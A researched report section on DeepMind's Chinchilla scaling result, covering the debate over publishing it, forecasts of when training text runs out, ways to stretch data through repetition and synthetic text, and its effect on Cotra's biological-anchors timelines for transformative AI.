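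Supporters of openness often have a different kind of information in mind, such as test results that show what a model can and cannot do. Such results help governments and the public prepare but give competitors only limited help in training a better model, whereas a scaling rule helps competitors directly. A person could reasonably want laboratories to publish every test of a dangerous capability and still think DeepMind should have held this paper back for a while.

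### Three proposed safeguards, applied to Chinchilla

Wasil and colleagues recommend three procedures for deciding what to publish. One is a review board with at least one member from each of a laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read the abstracts of new papers, choose perhaps three to ten important decisions a year for full review, and recommend publishing the work, keeping it secret, or publishing it with some details removed. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, so it could have made that committee consider catastrophic risks instead of creating a new board.

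Removing details from the Chinchilla paper would have achieved little. Wasil and colleagues take the idea partly from biology. In 2011, an American advisory board asked scientists to leave critical methods out of a paper on making a bird flu virus spread through the air. Readers could learn that such a virus was possible without learning how to make it. Chinchilla's finding is itself the method, so a reader who knows that parameters and tokens should grow together doesn't need the tables. In practice, a board would have had to choose between publishing the paper, delaying it and keeping it secret.

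The next proposal is a questionnaire for researchers to fill in before a major release. The table applies some of its questions to DeepMind's paper. The answers are inferences from the evidence above, since DeepMind never published such an assessment.

| Question | Likely answer for the Chinchilla paper |
|---|---|
| If another group released this, would it change our own thinking or speed up our work? | Yes. DeepMind had designed Gopher by the old rule and would have changed its next model. |
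| What would it do to the pace of AI progress? | A one-time gain of a few months for most developers of very large models. |
| How much would incautious developers benefit? | As much as careful ones with the same budget, if they could obtain enough text. |
| Could it plausibly contribute to a catastrophe? | Only indirectly, by helping a careless developer reach a dangerous capability sooner. |
| Could a more limited release achieve the same benefits? | Partly. Selected outsiders could have checked the formula in confidence, but the public could not have used it. |

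The form has no direct question about how soon someone else would make the same discovery. For Chinchilla, that matters more than almost anything the form does cover. A reviewer who expected a rival to publish within three months would have had little reason to object to publication, but one who gave the same answers and expected the secret to last for years could have recommended keeping it.

The remaining proposal deals with rediscovery more directly, and Wasil and colleagues name the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of a result it should cover. Researchers would write their paper, give it a secure time stamp and store it in an encrypted private archive with their reasons for withholding it. When another team published a similar result, the researchers would release theirs and could prove they had been first. If nobody did so within a set period, they could publish anyway. Robert Hooke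 did something similar in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram and explained it later.

This would have let DeepMind keep its lead while the secret lasted and some of the credit afterwards, though Wasil and colleagues expect citations and press coverage to be split between the two teams. That loss of credit matters to a laboratory that recruits people through its papers. Someone would also have had to decide what counted as a similar result, such as whether a model report qualified if it mentioned a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter without explaining it.

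The arrangement has a further weakness if it becomes common. If OpenAI had also discovered the rule in 2022 and put its own paper in a private archive, each company would have been waiting for the other to publish. Both would have benefited from the method while outside researchers and governments knew nothing about it. Only the time limit would then have made the result public, so it would have to be a firm deadline and not just an option to publish.

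A fixed delay of six months to a year would have been a reasonable compromise for this paper. It would have done outside researchers little harm, and DeepMind had already waited about that long with Gopher. The benefit would also have been modest, since the delay could have held other developers back by only a few months.

### How publication practice has changed

Leading laboratories became more guarded about publishing soon afterwards. Wasil and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, suggested to TIME in 2023 that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end. Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

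Those two motives would lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each one matters. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a news report on Google's response to OpenAI's chatbot, describes a new requirement that the company's researchers get additional approval before publishing relevant work. Some researchers feared that others would publish their discoveries first. So8res suspected that DeepMind was already withholding various results, and approved.

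Hassabis has since said that openness is almost always good, except for technology that people can also use to do harm. He includes in that exception artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. DeepMind still publishes at length about safety. In April 2025 it released a 145-page paper, co-written by company co-founder Shane Legg, on its approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Outsiders can't easily measure how much capabilities research it withholds, because an unpublished paper normally leaves no public trace.

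Now that developers publish less, it is also harder to see how they use the Chinchilla result. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* could still classify the smallest Llama 3 model as overtrained, because Meta had disclosed the model's size and the amount of its training data. Outsiders had to estimate both figures for GPT-4.

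## Forecasts of when training text would run out

Any developer who adopted DeepMind's rule needed far more text than before, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not estimated how much there was. In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took up the question in *chinchilla's wild implications*. According to *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of Epoch AI research by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), nostalgebraist argued that training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models.

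Over the next two years, forecasters predicted that developers would run out of training text sometime between 2023 and 2040. The earliest of those dates have passed, and developers have since trained on several times as much text as was thought to exist. Safety researchers took an interest because a shortage could slow AI progress and change who leads it.

### Why equal scaling makes text a limit

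A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as many tokens under DeepMind's rule and about 3.5 times as many under the 2020 rule. The supply of text grows much more slowly than either rule requires. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute developers spend on pre-training quadruples. At that pace, a developer following DeepMind's rule would double its training text every year and need ten times its current amount in a little over three years, compared with about six years under the 2020 rule.

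Nardo reports Nostalgebraist's estimate that all publicly available text came to 3.2 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's training had already used 1.4 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.2 trillion tokens are enough for a model of 160 billion parameters, which would take about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. That is a fifth more than Google had just used to train PaLM, so the next large training run could reach the limit. Under Nardo's version of the 2020 rule, which DeepMind had corrected, the same text would have lasted until someone had nearly 9,000 times PaLM's compute.

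Epoch's account of the post is slightly more pessimistic. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the full paper behind Epoch's summary, says nostalgebraist expected the stock of text to allow models no more than 1.6 times Chinchilla's size. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2.3 times. The post used DeepMind's faulty constants, as *Chinchilla Scaling* points out. Those constants call for more tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the difference.

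### Nardo's dates

Nardo turned the 3.2 trillion tokens into a forecast. The trend Nardo had fitted to 45 language models gives the number of training tokens, D, in terms of T, the number of years since the start of 2018:

log₁₀ D = 0.356 × T + 9.88

The logarithm of 3.2 trillion is 12.505, so the trend reaches the cap when T is 7.37, in May 2025. Nardo then assumed that compute would keep growing at the same pace but that developers would switch to DeepMind's formula after April 2022. The line becomes steeper:

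log₁₀ D = 0.450 × T + 9.81

This reaches the cap when T is 5.99, in the last days of December 2023. On these assumptions, training text would run out about 17 months earlier under the new rule.

From then on, the number of tokens stays at 3.2 trillion and all additional compute goes into parameters. Nardo concluded, oddly but correctly, that DeepMind's result, which had favoured smaller models, could make models grow faster once the training text ran out.

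The table compares Nardo's two lines with three models released later. The second line ignores the cap, to show how much text developers would have used if they had not run out. DBRX is a model from the software company Databricks.

| Date | Old trend | DeepMind's formula | Actual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 0.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion | LLaMA 65B, 1.4 trillion |
| March 2024 | 1.3 trillion | 4.1 trillion | DBRX, 12 trillion |
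| April 2024 | 1.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | Llama 3, 15 trillion |

LLaMA closely matched Nardo's forecast. Fourteen months later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times the estimated total of 3.2 trillion, which should have run out less than four months earlier. Repetition can't explain the difference, because even if Meta had used every token four times, it would have needed 3.75 trillion different ones. The stock of text was therefore much larger than estimated, and developers increased their use of it faster than Nardo expected, partly because they began to overtrain their models.

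The forecast also assumed that text was free up to the cap of 3.2 trillion tokens and unobtainable beyond it. Nardo acknowledged that the cost of each additional token would probably rise gradually as developers used up the easy sources, and planned a separate report on those costs. A gradual rise would make "running out" less abrupt, because developers would pay for better filtering, licences or transcription, and would train somewhat larger models on somewhat less text than the compute-optimal amount.

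### Epoch AI's estimates of the stock

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to compare the growth of training sets with the growth of the supply of text. They projected demand for text in two ways. One extended the historical trend, in which the largest training sets had doubled about every 16 months. The other used forecasts of available compute to calculate the compute-optimal number of tokens.

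To estimate the supply of text, Villalobos and colleagues separated high-quality text from the rest. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed a test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing by Wikipedia's contributors or upvotes from readers. They estimated that digitised books held 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public code the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. They assumed that these three sources would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, and so put the total supply of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words.

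They estimated the total amount of text by combining five rough methods, including one based on the output of popular websites and another on how much human speech digital devices record. The result was about 740 trillion words, with a range covering three orders of magnitude. The largest training set at the time held about 2 trillion words.

Epoch revised the estimate in June 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The effective stock leaves out text too poor to train on and counts good text more than once, because a developer can use it repeatedly. A token is about 0.8 English words.

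| Estimate | Stock | 90 per cent interval | Median date of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | 4.6 to 17 trillion | 2024 |
| 2022, all text | 740 trillion words | 69 to 71,000 trillion | 2032 (historical trend) or 2040 (compute) |
| 2024, effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 2028 |

Two findings account for most of the revision. In 2023, other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could make better training text than collections of books and papers. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised Epoch's estimate of good text fivefold. Work on repeated text multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, the two changes raise the old figure of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new estimate.

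Epoch's 2022 forecast of demand was fairly accurate. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, more than Epoch's central estimate of all high-quality text, and Meta reached that amount in the year Epoch had predicted. But Epoch's definition of high-quality text failed. Villalobos and colleagues had said their dates might be wrong if better ways were found to extract good text from poor sources, and this is roughly what happened.

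The 2024 forecast gives an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. If the largest training sets double every year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they reach 300 trillion in a little over four years, in the summer of 2028, near the middle of that interval. Epoch expected that a developer could afford a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs by then.

Overtraining makes training text run out sooner. With the same compute, training at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters takes ten times as many tokens and a tenth as many parameters. If the number of tokens used doubles every year, a tenfold increase equals 3.3 years of growth, so Epoch's date for this scenario moves from 2028 to 2025. At five times the ratio, the date is 2027. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained at about ten times the ratio.

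Nothing suggests that the 2025 scenario came true. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically held between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens in January 2026. Annual doubling from Llama 3 would have given nearly 50 trillion by then. The comparison is rough, because a typical range leaves out the largest models and leading companies rarely disclose their figures. The same source puts the text in Common Crawl, a free archive of over 300 billion web pages, at more than 100 trillion tokens before filtering. That is close to Epoch's 2022 estimate of 96 trillion words for the same archive, so the raw supply looks reasonably well known, though it is less certain how much of it is worth training on.

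Using all the text once would not stop progress immediately either. A developer could train a larger model on the same 300 trillion tokens, though the model would be undertrained. With Epoch's constants, the data term makes up about half of the loss above the minimum when compute is split optimally between parameters and data. Even unlimited parameters could therefore only halve that loss, roughly the same gain as from using 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains level off after the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude more compute.

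### Repeated text

Before 2023, most language models were trained on nearly all of their text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what happens when a developer has to reuse text. They trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes through the same text. Their largest model's final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion tokens.

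To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches 16 × U. The table shows the results, using nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens as an example.

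| Passes through the text | Equivalent in new text | From 3.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 3.2 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 12 trillion |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 34 trillion |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 48 trillion |
| Unlimited | 16 times | 51 trillion |

Training on the same text four times would have moved Nardo's forecast of when text would run out from December 2023 to about April 2025, even if the stock of text had been as small as nostalgebraist thought. But the sixteenth pass through the text improves the model much less than the second, and any pass that improves it only a little wastes compute.

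Repetition also changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of adding parameters falls faster than the benefit of repeating the data, so a developer short of text should put most of its additional compute into more passes over the data. They confirmed this with a compute budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 25 billion unique tokens. A model with 27 per cent fewer parameters reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla rule.

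Computer code can fill part of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the ordinary text with Python code without worsening performance on tests of ordinary language. They suggest adding an equal amount of code to the text and training on the combined data four times, which gives eight times as many tokens as using the text once. However, Epoch estimated in 2022 that there was much less public code than text.

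Under the formula, further repetition never raises the loss, but in practice it can. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs with many passes over the data, and left most of those runs out when fitting the formula. Kim and colleagues saw the same with 200 million tokens of web text. After too many passes, their models overfitted, learning the particular training text at the expense of patterns that hold for other text.

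They reduced the problem by strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero to discourage memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their outputs, which helped more than training one larger model. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the combined method would need 5.17 times less text than the standard one to perform as well.

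Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the group's improvement. They predict that the savings will persist with more text. This is a very long extrapolation, since Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times the size of their main one.

Another approach uses diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden or corrupted parts of a text instead of predicting it from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models gain more from repeated text than left-to-right models do. These methods use more compute to make up for limited text, which suits a developer whose compute is growing faster than its supply of text.

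### Synthetic text and other sources

A language model can also write training text for another model. The simplest method, called rephrasing, is to have it rewrite existing web pages in a cleaner style or as questions and answers. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results.

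The gain from mixing may be smaller in practice. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, whereas leading developers filter theirs heavily, so some of the benefit probably came from cleaning up bad text. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well. If developers keep the synthetic share near a third, the mixture has only 1.5 times as many tokens as the human text alone. Any greater saving of human text has to come from models learning more from each token.

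One concern is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased text, but found the predicted pattern in mixtures with synthetic textbooks. They tested only one generation of models, while the theory concerns repeated generations. Developers could also train on model output unintentionally by collecting web pages written by chatbots.

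Later work tries to get more from each human document. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages while staying faithful to the originals, since normal filtering discards much of what developers collect. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests how the loss changes as a model writes more versions of each document to mix with the real ones. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports better results than other public synthetic training sets but warns that there is "no silver bullet". Good synthetic text is hard to make, may be very expensive, and becomes harder to use well with larger models.

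The evidence supports using synthetic text as a supplement to human-written text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Rephrasing extends these gains to general text, but it still requires human-written documents.

Images and video are another large source. Epoch counts one image, or one second of video, as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, the 4.4 trillion images in its central estimate from 2022 would come to about 130 trillion tokens. This conversion doesn't measure how much a model learns from them. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence of some synergy from training on an even mixture of text and another medium, but a photograph of a street is unlikely to help a model much with law or chemistry.

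Developers could also train on private messages and posts on closed platforms. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging services about the same. Adding these to the web could bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion, but this would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand doubles every year. They doubted that developers would use much of this text, because much of it is low quality and using it would seriously violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits.

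### Scarcity as a brake

If progress depends on larger training runs, a shortage of text could slow it and leave more time for safety research. In Fortune (2024), a member of Epoch's team described scaling up models as probably the most important way to improve them. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Nardo's report, argued that language models needed far too much data for the existing approach to lead to AGI, since human brains learn from orders of magnitude less.

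Epoch itself never counted on a data shortage to slow AI progress. In 2022, when its forecast had good text running out before 2026, Villalobos and his co-authors polled colleagues and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a 10 per cent chance that scaling would stall for lack of data, according to the 2024 version of their paper. Developers had always spent far more on chips than on data, so they could respond to a shortage by moving some of that money to data.

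Such a response may not work in time. Paradiddle, another commenter on Nardo's report, pointed out that research can stagnate for long periods because important insights are hard to find, whereas it is easier to predict when larger models will be feasible. This is the best argument for expecting some delay. But methods for repeating and rephrasing text already exist, and over two years of research Epoch moved its own forecast date four years later.

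A shortage could also push developers towards training methods that are harder to oversee. As alternatives to human text, Villalobos and colleagues mention models that learn from conversations with users or by acting autonomously and running experiments in the real world. They expect AI to need this kind of learning to surpass human knowledge. A system trained mainly by acting in the world may be more dangerous than one trained to predict text, so safety researchers who hope a shortage will slow AI development should ask what developers would do instead.

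### Who gains from private data

Nardo expected that running out of public text would favour whoever could get text that others could not. Facebook, Google and Apple would have an advantage over OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Governments most willing and able to take data from their citizens would also have an advantage, so Nardo expected China to gain relative to the European Union.

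This argument has some force because developers have trained on much of the same text, so exclusive text is one of the few ways to stand out. More than 60 per cent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on Common Crawl, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*.

The list of winners was less convincing. A commenter objected that Google and DeepMind had the same parent company. Nardo replied that little information flowed between them, citing PaLM, and suspected that sharing private user data would be illegal. Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research team in April 2023, which removed much of that separation. OpenAI has remained a leading developer, and its chatbot gives it a large private collection of conversations.

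Private text would add at most a year and a half to Epoch's forecast, because that figure assumes one developer could combine all of it, when the text belongs to rival companies. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a single company such as Google could probably get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about ten times as much. Reaching 10,000 trillion words would take a worldwide effort to record messages, calls and meetings.

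A state could come closer to that than a company, and Villalobos and colleagues mention mass surveillance as a possible source. However, everyday conversation contains little of the specialised knowledge that makes books and papers valuable. The stronger worry may be that governments have another reason to collect private text if they believe more of it will help them build advanced AI, whether or not it improves the models much.

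### Fewer actors to coordinate

Nardo also argued that a shortage of public text should make it easier to coordinate on AI governance. Only about a dozen organisations have massive private collections of text, they know who the others are, and a small group can usually reach an agreement more easily than a large one.

This works only if private text is essential. Kang and colleagues found that generator models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better synthetic text, and many organisations can run an 8-billion-parameter model. Meta and Databricks both released models trained on over 10 trillion tokens, and other developers can use these models to generate training text or build on them directly. The warning about cost in *BeyondWeb* suggests that more developers will be excluded because they can't afford synthetic text than because data is secret, and the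 cost of chips already keeps most developers from building the largest models.

A small number of actors doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Nardo's dozen would include rival companies and probably governments that distrust each other. They would also be competing for the scarce resource that had made them important. An agreement would need a way to check that members were keeping to it, and outsiders can't easily inspect private data.

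### Skills with plenty of data and skills with little

Nardo was more confident that, if learning requires a great deal of text, models would master subjects with plenty of it sooner than subjects with little. For example, progress should be faster on MMLU's mathematics questions than on its biology questions, because a computer can generate elementary mathematics problems indefinitely but not new biological facts.

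AI research itself is the worrying case, because the literature on making AI more capable is many orders of magnitude larger than the literature on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nardo therefore expected AI to become good at capabilities research before it could help much with alignment. This would weaken the hope that AI could solve the safety problem in time, so Nardo suggested compiling and expanding a dataset of alignment research.

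The main objection is that skills transfer between subjects. Alignment research uses programming, statistics and careful argument, all of which a model can learn from other text. Muennighoff and colleagues found a small example of this when adding Python code to a training set sharply raised scores on two tests of ordinary language, one of which required reasoning about a short story. Chinchilla's results also fit the simple version of Nardo's argument poorly, since the model did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic despite training on more text.

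A larger alignment dataset could still help, but a developer can't make up for a small one by repeating it endlessly. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times significantly damaged a model. Training an existing model further on alignment is more promising. Kim and colleagues did this with mathematics, and their method got better results from 4 billion tokens than the standard method got from 73 billion.

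Progress with synthetic text suggests a better reason for the same concern. Synthetic text has worked most reliably where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Much capabilities research has such a check, because a researcher can measure whether a change lowers the loss. Many alignment questions have none, including whether a model would behave well in an untested situation. More papers would not fix that, so a developer who wants AI to help with alignment also needs reliable ways to tell good answers from bad ones.

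## The biological anchors forecast after Chinchilla

DeepMind's rule also affected the best-known forecast of when AI would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her method, called biological anchors, uses the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra had based one step, a rule for how much data a brain-sized model needs, largely on the scaling laws of 2020.

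Correcting that rule makes her forecast later, although DeepMind had found a way to get better models from the same compute. Several safety researchers thought this finding should make the forecast earlier.

### How the forecast works

Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the brain performs each second. She then imagined a neural network that takes about as much compute to run, which determines its number of parameters, N. In her report, the number of training examples a network needs grows as N^0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many.

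An example may be much longer than a token. To learn a skill such as managing a project, a model might have to work for hours before anyone could tell whether it had done well. Cotra called the length of such an example the effective horizon length, H, and measured it in subjective seconds, where a second is roughly what a language model processes in predicting one token. Training compute is then proportional to:

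N × H × N^0.8 = H × N^1.8

Nobody knew which horizon transformative AI would require, so Cotra worked through several, from seconds to years. She averaged the results with those of other anchors, including the computation performed by all animals' brains during evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, the forecast gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

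These are the dates by which developers could afford the training run, but they might still be unable to carry it out. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), ten months before DeepMind's paper, Cotra said that a lack of data or training environments could delay transformative AI. It could also come sooner, for example if many specialised models together had the same effect as one general model.

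### The correction to the data rule

Within days of the paper's release, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and suggested that it had implications for Cotra's forecast. The researcher Jacob Hilton worked out the most direct one. If data should grow in proportion to model size N rather than as N^0.8, training compute grows as N² rather than N^1.8. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of 2022, the difference is a factor of 100,000^0.2, or ten.

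The table compares the two rules with the compute-optimal rule Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, under which tokens grow only as N^0.37.

| Rule | Data for a model 100,000 times larger | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, N^0.37 | 70 times as much | 7 million times as much |
| Cotra, N^0.8 | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, N | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

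Cotra's exponent was therefore much closer to DeepMind's than to the one laboratories had used to justify models like GPT-3. It resembles another result from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the amount of text a model needs to avoid overfitting grows as about N^0.74. Her forecast therefore needs a smaller correction than the laboratories' method for training language models did.

Hilton estimated that the tenfold increase would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one relied on the brain-sized network rather than the other anchors. The delay depends on how quickly affordable compute grows. Counting better algorithms as extra compute, Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, a rate at which tenfold growth takes 1.8 years. She expected spending growth to slow eventually. If it stopped altogether, growth would come only from cheaper chips and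 better algorithms, each of which she expected to double the compute a dollar buys about every two and a half years. Together they would double it every 15 months, so tenfold growth would take a little over four years.

Even this probably overstates the effect. After checking Cotra's report, nostalgebraist pointed out that she had used a broad range of exponents, not just 0.8, and had given substantial probability to data growing in proportion to model size or faster. DeepMind's result ruled out some of the lower values in that range but didn't move the whole forecast by a factor of ten. Nostalgebraist concluded that the news mattered less than it had first seemed.

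Data supply is a separate problem. One reader of Cotra's work noted that her median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points, about seven times nostalgebraist's estimate of all public text. If Hilton's factor of ten applied in full, the figure would rise to 220 trillion, not far below Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 300 trillion. Web text would also be the wrong kind of data for any horizon longer than a token, so developers would have to create tasks for the model to practise on.

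### Why a better method gives a later date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, objected to Hilton's conclusion. DeepMind had shown that developers could reach any given level of performance with less compute than they had thought, and he argued that this should bring transformative AI closer. He suggested lowering the estimate, in Cotra's framework, of how many parameters a transformative model would need.

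Nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should move earlier, unless a shortage of data prevented it, but explained why Cotra's forecast would move later. Cotra bases the parameter count on the compute needed to run a brain, so her forecast doesn't switch to a smaller model if researchers learn to get more from small ones. It still gives the date when a model that takes that much compute to run becomes affordable to train, even if that model would by then be far better than the job requires.

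The Chinchilla formula can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the brain corresponds to 10 trillion parameters, a figure one participant in these discussions used, and that a forecaster had expected to train a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens. The losses below use the constants from Epoch's refit and exclude the formula's fixed part.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum |
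|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.043 |
| Same size, 20 tokens per parameter | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.027 |
| Cheapest way to reach the original loss | 3 trillion | 46 trillion | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.043 |

After Chinchilla, a forecaster who thinks transformative AI requires a brain-sized model trained on the compute-optimal amount of data would estimate that it takes ten times as much compute as before. One who thinks it requires a loss 0.043 above the minimum would estimate 30 per cent less. The exact losses mean little at this scale, but the first forecaster would still move their date later and the second would move theirs earlier.

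When Cotra later defended her approach, another reader put the objection more sharply, arguing that the older scaling law still described models trained the old way. Developers could keep training models that way, so finding a better method could only make transformative AI easier to reach. This is correct for a fixed level of performance. The reply was that Cotra's approach makes sense if the brain is trained on roughly the optimal amount of data for its size. In that case, DeepMind's result is evidence that earlier estimates of how much learning goes into a brain were too low.

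Hilton didn't think the effect Kokotajlo described would outweigh the one he described himself. To do so, it would have to equal several years of progress beyond what forecasters already expected, and he thought it was far smaller. Ho and colleagues' later estimate of 8 to 17 months of ordinary algorithmic progress supports his view, and the corrected saving for PaLM is even smaller. A forecaster who works from performance should therefore have moved the date earlier by perhaps a year at most, and some of that progress was already in the trend.

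Such a forecaster also has to know how quickly loss falls as data grows. Nostalgebraist suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had overestimated this rate, because their learning-rate schedule would have made the runs with little text look worst and so exaggerated the benefit of adding more. If so, developers should use more of their compute to train on additional text, as DeepMind found, but should expect each doubling of text to reduce loss by less than the 2020 curves implied.

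### Whether the brain is undertrained

Soon after DeepMind's paper, a reader of the *Alignment Newsletter* challenged the assumption that a brain gets the optimal amount of data for its size. The reader argued that people, like Gopher, learn from too little data for the size of their brains, at least where text is concerned. An AI system with substantially fewer parameters than the brain could then match human performance, given enough training data. The reader had moved towards earlier dates for this reason.

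Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, thought this was a reasonable way to use the result and offered some support for it. Doubling the data takes a developer the same amount of compute as doubling the model. In evolution, however, a brain twice as large burns more energy, while a childhood twice as long makes the child much more likely to die before having children of its own. Natural selection would therefore favour a large brain that learns from little data over a smaller one that learns from more.

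This is hard to check numerically because nobody knows what counts as one data point for a person. The table covers three definitions from the discussions, assuming a brain with 10 trillion parameters and about 30 years, or a billion seconds, of life.

| One data point is | Data points in 30 years | Per parameter | Compared with 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second of experience | 10⁹ | 0.0001 | 200,000 times too few |
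| One pass of signals through the brain | 10¹² | 0.1 | 200 times too few |
| One bit from the senses | 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 50 times too many |

Under the last definition, the brain is overtrained, like the smallest Llama 3 model, and this reverses the argument. But much sensory input is redundant, because one second of vision closely resembles the next, so the true figure is probably well below 1,000.

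Shah also gave the main counterargument, that biological learning may work better than the training of artificial networks and follow a different scaling law. The compute figures are some evidence for this. One commenter estimated that a 30-year-old's brain has performed the equivalent of about 10²³ FLOPs. If the brain were just a badly proportioned language model, DeepMind's rule would let a developer do at least as well with that compute by training about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. Chinchilla had six times as much compute, in close to the best proportions, and didn't come near the general ability of an adult. The brain seems to make up for having less data by learning more from each example.

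Part of that advantage may have been in place before birth. Another commenter suggested treating evolution as the brain's main training run, which used an enormous amount of data but had to limit the size of the model. Someone else replied that the genome is far too small to hold much of what a person knows, and credited human culture instead, because people spend decades studying material that earlier generations selected and organized. Under either explanation, a count of what one person sees and hears leaves out much of what produced that person's abilities.

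A large model may also be preferable to a small one with the same performance, because larger models learn more from each token. A small model trained for a very long time might match a person on familiar tasks but take much longer to learn a new task, and transformative AI may depend on learning new things quickly.

These objections don't refute a more modest version of the argument, which is that the number of parameters in a brain is a poor guide to the size of a transformative model unless the forecaster also asks how much data each will learn from. Nardo later considered anchoring forecasts to human data for this reason. The evidence doesn't show how much smaller than a brain such a model could be, so a forecaster who replaced Cotra's parameter count with a lower one would be guessing. DeepMind's experiments can't provide the number because they covered transformers trained on text.

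### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra published new probabilities on 2 August 2022, four months after DeepMind's paper. These are her personal estimates, and she said her earlier ones had been close to the biological anchors model's results.

| Chance of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2040 |
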